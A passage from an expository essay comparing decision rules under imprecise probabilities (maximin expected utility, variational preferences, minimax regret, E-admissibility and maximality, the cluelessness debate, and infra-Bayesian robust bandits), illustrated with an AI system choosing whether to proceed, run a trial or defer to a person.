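The fifth axiom, certainty independence, weakens a standard one. Ordinary expected utility requires that an agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, meaning it gives the same lottery in every state.

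The urn shows why independence is restricted to mixtures with constant acts. The lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent prefers red. If each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow, the red mixture wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}y$, which can be as low as 1/6. The black mixture wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(b + y) = 1/3$, however the other balls are split between black and yellow. The agent now prefers the black mixture, because yellow hedges black but not red. A constant act can't hedge anything, so mixing it in shouldn't reverse a preference.

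The sixth axiom is uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it ranks any mixture of them at least as high as $f$. For instance, it is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, but it prefers to hedge by tossing a coin to choose between them.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a non-empty, closed and convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that

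$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\,dP \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \int u(g)\,dP,$$

where $f \succeq g$ means that the agent ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$, and $u$ is not constant. When it chooses, the agent therefore solves

$$\max_{f}\,\min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\,dP.$$

The set $C$ is unique, and $u$ is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The hard part of the proof is finding the set $C$. The axioms give each act a value, equal to the utility of the constant act that the agent considers equally good. Certainty independence ensures that multiplying an act's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes its value in the same way. Uncertainty aversion ensures that the value of a sum of payoffs is at least the sum of their values. For each act, a separation theorem then gives a distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its value and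 every other act's expected utility is at least that other act's value. $C$ is the closed convex hull of all these distributions. Ozdenoren and co-authors later derived the same rule for Savage acts, whose outcomes are not lotteries.

The theorem is a reply to the charge that worst-case reasoning is arbitrary, because the agent still has complete and transitive preferences and gives up only the part of the independence axiom that rules out hedging. But the set $C$ comes from the agent's preferences, as $P$ does in Savage's theorem, and the axioms don't require $C$ to contain every distribution consistent with the evidence. An agent whose evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.6 to 0.95 could satisfy all six axioms while acting on a set that runs from 0.8 to 0.9.

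### A game against nature

Troffaes describes the rule as a game. The agent chooses an option, and then an imaginary opponent, nature, chooses the distribution in the set that minimizes the agent's expected gain. The agent does best against this opponent by choosing the option with the highest lower expectation.

In many games it pays to be unpredictable, and the same can be true here. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between $f$ and $g$. If nature has to pick the distribution before the coin lands, then

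$$\min_{p \in P}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}E_p(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}E_p(g)\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\underline{E}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\underline{E}(g).$$

The left side is larger whenever no single distribution is worst for both options. If nature picks the distribution after the coin lands, the agent gets only the right side, and randomising is no better than choosing the better option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's setting assumes the favourable order, in which nature picks first, because it mixes the options within each state.

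Troffaes's coin, with a chance of heads between 28% and 70%, shows how much randomising can raise the lower expectation. The bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails has a lower expectation of 2.28. The bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads has a lower expectation of only 1.2. An agent that takes the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2 averages 2.4 on either outcome, so its expectation is 2.4 whatever the coin's bias.

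Troffaes's full list of options includes a certain payment of 2.35, which maximin expected utility selects if the agent can't randomise. This is a little awkward for the rule, because the certain payment isn't the best option at any probability of heads. The problem disappears if the agent can randomise. With finitely many options, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that the best mixture is also optimal under the least favourable distribution in the set. Here, that distribution gives heads a probability of 40%, which makes the two bets equally good. So in any one choice, the agent acts like a precise Bayesian with a pessimistic prior. But that prior can change with the options on offer, which is how the agent avoids the contradiction in Ellsberg's urn.

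Randomising protects an AI system against an attacker who must choose an attack before seeing the system's random choice, but not against one who can see it first.

### Between expected utility and Wald's maximin

If the credal set has one member, the rule reduces to maximising expected utility. If the set contains every distribution, one of them puts all the probability on an option's worst state, so the option's lower expectation is the utility of its worst outcome. The rule is then the same as Wald's maximin. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that Wald thought maximin reasonable when the prior doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it.

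Neither limit accounts for the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. No single probability distribution is consistent with them, and Wald's rule ranks all four bets equally because each might pay nothing. Judging each bet by its worst plausible expectation does account for these choices, because it uses the known fact that a third of the balls are red.

In the running example, the lower expectations are 3 for deferring, 1 for the trial and −2 for proceeding, so the system defers. It would proceed only if the lower end of the range were above about 0.767, where proceeding becomes better than deferring. The trial is still never the best option. Randomising between the options doesn't help, because no option has a lower expectation at a higher $p$ than at 0.6.

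A precise Bayesian applies the same threshold to an average. Only evidence that raises the bottom of the range can change the cautious system's choice, so a good reason to think that conditions probably match may not be enough. The system would still defer if the range ran from 0.6 to 0.999.

Ellsberg noticed that a rule of this kind favours familiar practices, because people often know, or think they know, the odds of those practices, while the results of anything new are ambiguous. He added that their confidence may come from ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". The example has this weakness because it values deferring at exactly 3. If the reviewer's reliability were also in doubt, so that deferring could be worth anything from 0.5 to 3, its lower expectation would be 0.5 and the system would run the trial.

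### When one distribution decides everything

The least favourable member of the set determines the choice, however implausible it is. If 99 members of Joyce's committee, which stands for the credal set, put $p$ between 0.9 and 0.95 and one puts it at 0.6, the system defers. If that one member moved to 0.77, proceeding would have a lower expectation of 3.1 and the system would proceed, although the other 99 hadn't changed their estimates. If a member put $p$ at 0, proceeding would have a lower expectation of −20, however high its value in a match.

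Ellsberg's urn has the same problem. If the set allows for an urn with no black balls, a bet on black has a lower expectation of 0. The agent would then prefer red even if there were one red ball and 60 others. According to Ellsberg, many people still prefer red when there are 29 red balls instead of 30, but he expected them to switch once the known odds became bad enough. He thought that going by the worst expectation alone ignores probability judgements supported by evidence.

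One reply is that implausible distributions don't belong in the set. Ellsberg's own rule can be read this way. It starts from a best estimate $p_0$ and a degree of confidence $\rho$ in that estimate, between 0 and 1, and ranks each option by

$$\rho\, E_{p_0}(f) + (1-\rho)\,\underline{E}(f).$$

This is the same as maximin expected utility over a smaller set, in which every distribution has moved a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards $p_0$. In Ellsberg's illustration, $\rho$ is 1/4 and the best estimate gives each colour a probability of 1/3. The probability of black then ranges from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3. This narrower range still yields the common choices. If red balls were removed and the agent still expected half of the 60 other balls to be black, it would switch from betting on red to betting on black when only seven red balls were left.

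Suppose the system's best estimate is 0.9. The bottom of its range becomes $0.6 + 0.3\rho$, so it proceeds if $\rho$ is above about 0.56. More evidence should raise $\rho$, which gradually moves the system towards ordinary expected utility.

Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that this rule counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. His cautious agent replies that it knows how little evidence supports the estimate. It would use the estimate to bet pennies, but when the stakes are high it wants to know what else could happen. This seems a fair answer if the estimate doesn't already reflect how confident the agent is in it. A precise Bayesian would deny that this confidence gives the agent any reason to act differently in a single choice.

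Even with a smaller set, the rule gives full weight to a distribution just inside the boundary and none to one just outside it. Other rules rely less on the worst case. Leonid Hurwicz proposed also giving some weight to the best case, and smooth ambiguity rules average over the set, with extra weight on the distributions that give worse expectations.

### Penalties instead of a boundary

The economists Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini replace the edge with a penalty. Their variational preferences rank an act by

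$$V(f) = \min_{p}\left[E_p(u(f)) + c(p)\right],$$

where the minimum is over all distributions, and $c(p)$ is zero for at least one distribution and larger for less plausible ones. A distribution with a high penalty can still determine the value of an option, but only if the option does very badly under it. Maximin expected utility is the special case in which $c(p)$ is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

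Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had earlier used a particular penalty in their work on economic models that might be wrong. The agent has a reference model $q$, and the penalty is $\theta$ times the relative entropy of $p$ with respect to $q$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$c(p) = \theta \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\log\frac{p(\omega)}{q(\omega)}.$$

Economists call the resulting rankings multiplier preferences. The minimum then has an exact formula:

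$$V(f) = -\theta \log \sum_{\omega} q(\omega)\, e^{-u(f(\omega))/\theta}.$$

When $\theta$ is very large, the penalty for departing from $q$ is so high that the agent maximises expected utility under $q$. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, and the value approaches the utility of the worst outcome that has positive probability under $q$.

Suppose the system's reference model puts the probability of a match at 0.9. The three options then have these values:

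| Option | θ = 5 | θ = 10 | θ = 20 | No doubt about q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −8.6 | −0.7 | 4.0 | 7 |
| Staged trial | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Defer to a person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The system defers when $\theta$ is 5, runs the trial when it is 10 and proceeds when it is 20. The penalty is the same for every option, but a larger possible loss outweighs more of it, so an option with more at stake reaches its minimum at a lower match probability. With $\theta$ at 20, that probability is about 0.67 for proceeding and about 0.85 for the trial. The system now chooses the trial at an intermediate value of $\theta$, although choosing at random, with a 30% chance of proceeding and a 70% chance of deferring, would still do better.

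Under this rule, unlike maximin expected utility, the size of the stakes can change how options rank. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on the ranking as halving $\theta$, so a system with $\theta$ at 20 would choose the trial instead of proceeding if every payoff doubled. Certainty independence forbids this because it requires the ranking to stay the same when all acts are mixed with the same constant act, and mixing with a constant of zero utility only scales the stakes down. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini therefore weaken the axiom to require only that, for a fixed mixing weight, replacing one constant act with another leaves the ranking unchanged. This allows an agent to be more cautious when more is at stake, as Ellsberg's agent wanted to be when it distinguished pennies from serious money.

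Hansen and Sargent's penalty also doesn't reproduce the common choices in the urn example. If $q$ gives each colour a third, the formula assigns the same value to a bet on red as to a bet on black, because it uses only the probabilities under $q$. The agent is cautious about every probability, including the one it knows. The general variational form can reproduce the common choices by making the penalty infinite for any distribution in which red doesn't have a probability of one third. Without a restriction of this kind, the system in the table makes the same choices as a precise Bayesian with a credence of 0.9 and a stronger dislike of losses.

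The penalty also needs a reference model, and the evidence in the running example doesn't provide one. If $\theta$ stays at 20 but $q$ is 0.775, the midpoint of the range, proceeding is worth −1.6 and the trial is worth 2.3, so the system defers. The penalised rules are less sensitive to an implausible member of the set, but they again depend partly on a single estimate, which using a range was supposed to avoid.

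## The case for limiting regret or leaving several options open

Maximin expected utility judges each option by its worst case, without comparing it with the alternatives. But an option can have a terrible worst case simply because every option would do terribly in those conditions, and that is no reason to avoid it. Minimax regret allows for this by comparing each option with the best the agent could have done in the same conditions. Permissive rules remove the options that the evidence counts against and let the agent choose any of the rest.

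### Minimax regret

An option's regret under a distribution $p$ is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best available option under $p$. It measures lost utility, so an agent needn't feel anything to have it. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over the credal set $P$ is smallest. If $A$ is the set of available options, the agent solves

$$\min_{a \in A}\;\max_{p \in P}\left[\max_{b \in A} E_p(b) - E_p(a)\right].$$

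Savage proposed measuring losses this way in 1951, in a review of Wald's work. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) describes the same quantity as the most an agent could expect to gain by swapping its option for another.

In the running example, deferring is best at $p = 0.6$, with an expected utility of 3, and proceeding is best at $p = 0.95$, with an expected utility of 8.5. Each option's regret is a convex function of $p$, so it is largest at one end of the range.

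| Option | Regret at p = 0.6 | Regret at p = 0.95 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Staged trial | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Defer to a person | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The system runs the trial. Unlike maximin expected utility, the rule counts the gains the system would miss by deferring as well as the losses it would risk by proceeding. The system would proceed if the bottom of the range rose above about 0.633, whereas under maximin expected utility the bottom would have to rise above about 0.767.

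Regret also handles hopeless cases better. Suppose the credal set included a distribution under which an outside failure ruins the task and every option has an expected utility of −50. All three lower expectations would then be −50, and maximin expected utility couldn't rank the options. Every option has zero regret under that distribution because they all do equally well, so the system would still run the trial. This is one reason some researchers use regret as a training objective.

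Minimax regret picks the trial, even though it isn't the best option at any value of $p$, because it is never much worse than the best one. The same thing happens in the coin example from Troffaes. The certain payment of 2.35 is never the best option either, but its largest regret is 0.53, just below the 0.60 for the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails.

If the system can randomise, it no longer needs the trial. Suppose it proceeds with probability $q$ and otherwise defers. Its regret is $5q$ at the bottom of the range and $5.5(1-q)$ at the top. These are equal when $q = 11/21$, or about 0.524, which lowers the largest regret from 4 to about 2.62. This mixture is among the best options when $p$ is about 0.767, where proceeding and deferring tie. But 2.62 is the largest expected regret before the random draw. After the draw, the system either proceeds, with a possible shortfall of 5, or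 defers, with a possible shortfall of 5.5, and some designers would be uneasy about leaving that choice to chance.

### Why the menu matters

Now suppose the system isn't allowed to proceed, so it can only run the trial or defer. At $p = 0.6$, the trial falls short of deferring by 2. At $p = 0.95$, deferring falls short of the trial by 1.5. Deferring has the smaller maximum regret, so the system defers. It would have chosen the trial if proceeding had also been allowed, even though it wouldn't have proceeded.

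This happens because the option of proceeding adds 4 to the regret of both other options at the top of the range. Deferring already had its largest regret there, so that regret rises by the full 4, from 1.5 to 5.5. The trial had its largest regret at the bottom of the range, so its maximum rises by only 2.

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that under minimax regret, adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two. This can't happen under expected utility or maximin expected utility, because they give each option a value that doesn't depend on what else is available. A defender can answer that regret is about missed opportunities, and a system that could have proceeded has more to miss. That answer is reasonable for someone who cares about the missed opportunity itself, but less convincing for an AI system whose designers care about results, because deferring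 yields 3 whether or not proceeding was possible.

Limiting regret also carries a practical risk, because adding a tempting option that the system will never take can change what it does. Anyone who controls the list of options therefore has some control over the choice, and sometimes the system generates that list itself. This matters less if the list is fixed and complete, and comparing the system's results with what a better-informed agent would have achieved then seems a sensible measure of performance.

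### Giving weight to better cases

Hurwicz's rule also uses both ends of the range, but it doesn't compare options with one another. It ranks each by a weighted average of its lower and upper expectations,

$$\alpha\,\underline{E}(f) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{E}(f),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the worst case. With $\alpha = 1$ this is maximin expected utility, and with $\alpha = 0$ the agent picks the option with the highest upper expectation. In the running example, proceeding is worth $8.5 - 10.5\alpha$, the trial $4.5 - 3.5\alpha$ and deferring 3. The system proceeds if $\alpha$ is below about 0.524 and defers if it is higher.

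Every option that involves risk does worst at the same end of the range, so here Hurwicz's rule gives the same choices as a single credence of $0.95 - 0.35\alpha$. Equal weights give the midpoint, 0.775. The rule differs from expected utility when options do worst under different distributions, as bets on black and yellow do in Ellsberg's urn. The evidence doesn't determine $\alpha$, which expresses an attitude to ambiguity, so people who agree about the evidence can disagree about $\alpha$.

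The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji use the whole set instead of its ends. In their smooth ambiguity model, the agent has a distribution $\mu$ over the distributions in the set, and values an option at

$$V(f) = \int \varphi\big(E_p(f)\big)\,d\mu(p).$$

The function $\varphi$ is increasing. If it is linear, the agent averages over the distributions in the set and maximises expected utility. If it is concave, an extra unit of expected utility counts for more under a distribution where the option does badly, so the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies across the set.

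Suppose the system assigns equal probability to $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.95$, and $\varphi(x) = -e^{-x/10}$. Proceeding is then equivalent to a certain utility of about 1.9, the trial to about 2.6 and deferring to 3, so the system defers. Without the curve, it would use the average $p$, 0.775, and proceed. If it considered 0.95 three times as likely as 0.6, proceeding would be equivalent to about 4.7, and the system would proceed even with the curve.

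The model avoids the sharp boundary between included and excluded distributions that makes worst-case rules so sensitive to one implausible distribution. An unlikely distribution gets little weight unless an option does very badly under it. But the agent needs $\mu$, and an agent with a good basis for $\mu$ could have used it to average the distributions into a single probability. Levi's objection to weighting credences that the evidence merely permits also applies here.

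### Rules that leave several options permissible

Permissive rules need neither $\alpha$ nor $\mu$. Troffaes compares three of them.

Levi's rule permits only E-admissible options, those with the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier suggested much the same idea. In the running example, deferring is best when $p$ is below about 0.767 and proceeding is best when it is higher, so both are E-admissible, but the trial is not.

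Peter Walley's rule compares options in pairs. Option $b$ beats option $a$ if $\underline{E}(b-a) > 0$, which means that $b$ has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, so the agent would pay something to have $b$ instead of $a$. An option is maximal if no single alternative beats it. The trial does better than proceeding when $p$ is below 0.75 and better than deferring when $p$ is above 0.8, so neither alternative beats it across the whole range. Proceeding and deferring are also maximal, so the rule permits all three options.

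Interval dominance is weaker still. It removes an option only if the option's upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. In the example, the highest lower expectation is 3, for deferring. No option has an upper expectation below 3, so all three remain.

The coin example has enough options to separate the rules:

| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | E-admissible | Maximal | Survives interval dominance |
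|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safer bet | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certain payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Riskier bet on heads | 4.10 | −0.30 | No | No | Yes |
| Lopsided bet on tails | 0.50 | 3 | No | No | No |

The riskier bet on heads is worse than the plain bet whenever the chance of heads is below 75%, and every probability the evidence allows is below that. Interval dominance still keeps the riskier bet because it compares the two ranges of expected utility without checking which option is better at each probability. With $n$ options, it requires $2n$ upper and lower expectations, while maximality requires $n^2 - n$, so interval dominance takes less computation when there are more than three options. Troffaes suggests using it as a first screen, since it never removes an option that is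 maximal or E-admissible.

Every E-admissible option is maximal, and the two rules agree when there are only two options or when the agent can randomise. The trial, for instance, is no longer maximal once the system can choose at random between proceeding and deferring. An E-admissible option is best under at least one distribution in the set, and no mixture can beat it there because a mixture's expected utility is an average of the options' expected utilities. This seems a good reason to prefer E-admissibility, at least if the agent can randomise.

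Nakharutai and colleagues prove that minimax regret always selects a maximal option. If another option were better than the selected one under every distribution, it would also have less regret under every distribution. The running example shows that the selected option need not be E-admissible.

The case for permissive rules is that they rank options only when the evidence supports a ranking. If $p$ could be 0.6 or 0.95, the evidence doesn't determine whether proceeding is better than deferring, and a rule that ranks them relies on something else, such as an attitude to ambiguity or an arbitrary number. The discussion around Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) contains a careful version of this argument. If the probability functions in the set rank the options differently, the information behind them doesn't favour either. This concerns only what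 a comparison of expected values supports, and other considerations may still settle the choice.

Permissive rules also respond naturally to evidence, because options drop out as the range narrows and none come back. Only proceeding is left if the whole range lies above 0.767, and only deferring is left if it lies below. Maximin expected utility usually returns one answer even when the agent is completely ignorant, so a definite answer doesn't show that the agent knows much.

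### Cluelessness

If the set is wide enough, permissive rules may permit almost anything. A recent debate about this concerns charity more than AI. An impartial altruist wants to do whatever has the best total consequences for everyone, including people in the distant future. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that such a person has no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. His argument has three premises:

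1. To justify preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, one needs reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, there is no such reason, and the actions are incomparable.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse. We can describe some outcomes only vaguely, and we haven't thought of others at all.

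DiGiovanni compares actions by maximality, preferring one action over another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. He accepts that this leaves impartial altruism without practical guidance. He thinks honesty, compassion and other values can still guide action, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

Some critics, including Nate Soares, reply that people have to choose anyway, so they must be able to compare their options. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't create an impartial reason for either choice. He seems right, since someone who must pick one of two sealed boxes can do so without any evidence about the contents.

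Another criticism is that people who settle on precise estimates make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni replies that using average performance on past problems to judge a new one already assumes a probability distribution over problems. This reply works well for effects on the far future, where nobody can check the results. It is weaker for an AI system that does thousands of similar tasks, because its developers can count how often each rule did well. They still need some reason to think the next task resembles the earlier ones.

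William MacAskill responds that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni denies that not knowing the direction of these effects justifies treating good and bad as exactly equally likely, since discovering one new consideration should change one's view of those still undiscovered. In the comments, Robi Rahman takes this as good news, arguing that if people have information about the direction of the error, they should correct for it and act on the improved estimate. DiGiovanni replies that the information points in several directions and it is unclear how to combine it, which is different from having no information.

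Perhaps the most useful exchange for AI concerns ordinary decisions. Richard Ngo points out that people never have complete models of everyday problems either, yet they aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni agrees that they aren't clueless. He thinks intuitive comparisons can be trustworthy when people have an understanding of the mechanisms involved and a record of success in similar cases, but he argues that impartial altruists have neither. An AI system doing routine work may have both. It loses them as conditions move away from those in training, so its set should widen.

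*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be very hard without being beyond all reasonable judgement, and that it is too early to give up on further inquiry. DiGiovanni does allow that much more evidence and better concepts might make some actions comparable, but he expects such evidence and concepts to be very hard to get.

Other critics accept sets of probabilities but reject the maximality rule. *A note against the maximality rule* (2026), published under the name JohannWolfgang, considers someone who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. The rule permits this person to support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. JohannWolfgang objects that this result depends only on the two ends of the interval, even though most of the interval favours a pause, and compares the search for one unfavourable distribution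 to motivated reasoning.

The description of the rule is accurate, but a defender can deny that the rule discards anything. "Most of the interval" matters only if the values in it have weights, and an agent that could assign weights wouldn't need the interval. JohannWolfgang also suggests that the rule gives the same result as a precise credence with exactly even odds, but the two can respond differently to a small change in value. If deferring becomes worth 0.1 more, a precise agent that was indifferent between proceeding and deferring will defer, while a permissive agent whose range runs from 0.6 to 0.95 will still regard both as permissible. It is hard to say whether this insensitivity to small improvements is a virtue.

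In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), Elliott Thornley argues against the conclusion within DiGiovanni's framework. He imagines a proposition so obscure that its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. One option saves 100 lives if the proposition is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. The third option is maximal, because each of the others is worse than it under some distribution. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation, whatever the proposition's probability, so it is better than saving one life for certain by DiGiovanni's own standard.

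The sure life is in the same position as the trial in the running example. Thornley uses the result that, with finitely many options and a closed, convex set of distributions, each option that is best under no distribution in the set is beaten by some mixture of options. He concludes that it is wrong to choose such an option, even if one can't identify the mixture that beats it. He also concludes that it is permissible to choose any option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution in the set. This view is close to Levi's rule.

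The argument shows that some options can be compared even under nearly total ignorance, but it is less clear how many real options it excludes. Thornley first proposed a simple test, comparing a donation of \$5 with donations of \$4.99 and \$5.01. He reasoned that if no reflection could make \$5 better than both, it was never best. After a commenter pointed out that the three might tie, he conceded that the test doesn't rule options out and that the test he would need is much harder to apply. Jesse Clifton raised a different worry, about consistency over time, that the agent stops preferring the mixture once the coin has landed.

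Thornley's essay won a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026) that the competition attracted 76 entries and that the judges, who included Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds.

### When several options remain

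A system still has to do something when its rule permits several options. It could ask a person to choose whenever this happens. In the running example, the system would ask a person when its range included values on both sides of 0.767, and would otherwise act alone. Asking helps most if the person knows something the system doesn't. A person with the same evidence faces the same range, though they may have the authority to decide how much risk to take.

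People can't review hundreds of surviving options, so Nakharutai and colleagues propose a rule that returns at most $k$ of them. For each option on a possible shortlist, the rule finds the most it could lose to any option left off. The smallest of these losses is the shortlist's score, and the rule picks the shortlist with the lowest score. With $k = 1$, this is minimax regret, and the system would suggest the trial. With $k = 2$, it would suggest proceeding and deferring, because deferring could lose at most 1.5 to the trial, the only option left off. Omitting the best single option makes sense if the person can choose well between the other two, since the score ignores any loss from picking the wrong one.

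The system could also wait or run a test, if more evidence is likely to arrive. Suppose $p$ is a success rate that must be either 0.6 or 0.95, and a test that reduces utility by 0.5 would reveal which. After testing, the system would defer if $p$ is 0.6 and end up with 2.5, or proceed if $p$ is 0.95 and end up with 8. Its maximum regret would be 0.5, so minimax regret favours the test. Maximin expected utility doesn't, because the test lowers the worst case from 3 to 2.5. If the system judges the whole plan in advance by its worst case, it will refuse even a test that reduces utility very slightly.

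The system can also apply a second rule to the options the first one leaves. Levi suggested choosing the E-admissible option with the best worst case. If "best worst case" means the highest lower expectation, the system defers. If it instead applies minimax regret to the two E-admissible options, it proceeds, because the largest regrets are 5 for proceeding and 5.5 for deferring. If it applies minimax regret to all three maximal options, it runs the trial. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so the combination of rules determines the action. If developers don't specify a second rule, the system will still take one of the options, and habits it acquired in training may determine which.

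## The case for learning from partial hypotheses

The rules compared so far use a given credal set to make a single choice. A system that acts many times can also learn from the results. But standard Bayesian learning fails badly when every hypothesis is false, as it did for the agent that swung between two wrong theories of a fair coin. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that can't describe their whole environment. Each hypothesis describes part of what will happen and gives a credal set for the rest, so it can be true without being complete.

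Kosoy and Pathak are motivated by AI alignment. They imagine a world of many agents, where some (the AIs) try to act in the interests of others (their users). Each agent knows only part of what the others want and how they will behave, so it has to learn, often about agents as complicated as itself. Kosoy and Pathak hope to prove that a learner can do well in such a world, and to find one that runs in a reasonable time. The full theory also needs a way to update partial hypotheses, but its simplest guarantees concern repeated choices from a fixed list of options.

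### Why a learner can't describe its whole world

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that any set of hypotheses large enough to include an exact description of the physical world would be too large to use. Some researchers accept approximate models instead and let the guarantee weaken in proportion to the error. This approach usually requires the model to be roughly right everywhere, but real approximations tend to work in one region and fail outside it.

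The problem is harder when there are other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class $H$, which consists of every strategy that depends only on the last ten rounds. To find out which of these Bob is using, Alice has to keep records that go back further than ten rounds, so her own strategy is outside $H$ and Bob's assumption about her is false. Adding strategies with longer memories to $H$ doesn't help, because she then needs longer records. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A solution would be a broad and natural class that contains strategies able to learn any member of it. Researchers have made some progress with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, but the general problem is still open.

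The environment may also respond to the agent's policy, which is its plan for what to do in each situation. Omega, the predictor in Gelb's betting game, chose its question according to how Bob would answer. To hold a complete hypothesis about Omega, Bob would have to hold a model of himself. Kosoy and Pathak mention the similar case of two agents that run nearly the same source code.

### Why the usual alternative is often intractable

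Agnostic learning, which aims only to do about as well as the best fixed strategy in some class, works when the class is small. With $K$ options, $T$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$. For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 300. For a million options it is 100,000, but even a learner that earned nothing could fall short by at most 10,000, so the guarantee is empty.

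If there are infinitely many options, the learner needs some regularity that lets it infer one option's payoff from another's. A common assumption is that in each round the payoff is a linear function of the option's features. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day, where this assumption fails because a slight change in the timings may greatly alter traffic.

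The problem is worse when choices unfold over several steps. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier result showing that, for a family of such decision problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Even in supervised learning, some natural problems are easy if one of the hypotheses is exactly true and computationally intractable if none is.

Comparing an agent with the best strategy in hindsight is a demanding standard, because that strategy benefits from every favourable thing the environment happened to do. A less demanding standard is what the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known which partial hypothesis was true.

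### The robust bandit game

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options called arms, after the levers of slot machines. Kosoy introduced a version with partial hypotheses called imprecise bandits, which later papers call robust bandits.

The game has a set of arms $X$, a set of outcomes $D$, a set of hypotheses $H$ and a reward function $r(x, y)$ for playing arm $x$ and seeing outcome $y$. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns to every arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows all of this. Before play begins, an adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ from $H$. Each of the $T$ rounds then has four steps:

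1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks a distribution $P_t$ from the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. Chance draws an outcome $y_t$ from $P_t$, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives $r(x_t, y_t)$.

The adversary can pick a different distribution every round, based on everything that has happened so far. It stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open, such as the weather or other people's choices, and needn't be a real opponent. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it may have only a set of distributions for how the people in the house behave.

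The value of an arm under a hypothesis is its lower expectation, and the value of the hypothesis is that of its best arm:

$$v_h(x) = \min_{p \in h(x)} E_p\big(r(x,\cdot)\big), \qquad V_h = \max_{x \in X} v_h(x).$$

Here $E_p\big(r(x,\cdot)\big)$ is the expected reward of arm $x$ when outcomes follow the distribution $p$.

Writing $V^*$ for the value of the true hypothesis, the learner's regret over $T$ rounds is

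$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right].$$

The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, whichever hypothesis is true and whatever the adversary does. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

Kosoy works through a toy version of the traffic problem. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes at traffic lights. An arm is a set of timings for the lights, an outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus drivers' total waiting time. Each hypothesis specifies the average total number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the crossing road, but not how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema. That split may depend on the films showing or on the lights themselves.

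For any given timings, the worst division sends all the leisure traffic down the road with the longer average wait. The plan with the best guarantee therefore uses the same timings at both crossings. The learner can estimate both average waits by counting cars, without predicting who will go to the beach.

### Two arms and two partial hypotheses

Suppose there are two arms, A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1. Under hypothesis $h_A$, arm A gives a reward of at least 0.6 on average in every round, and B's rewards could be anything. Under $h_B$, arm B gives a reward of at least 0.7 on average in every round, and A's rewards could be anything.

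| Hypothesis | Guarantee from A | Guarantee from B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_A$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $h_B$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

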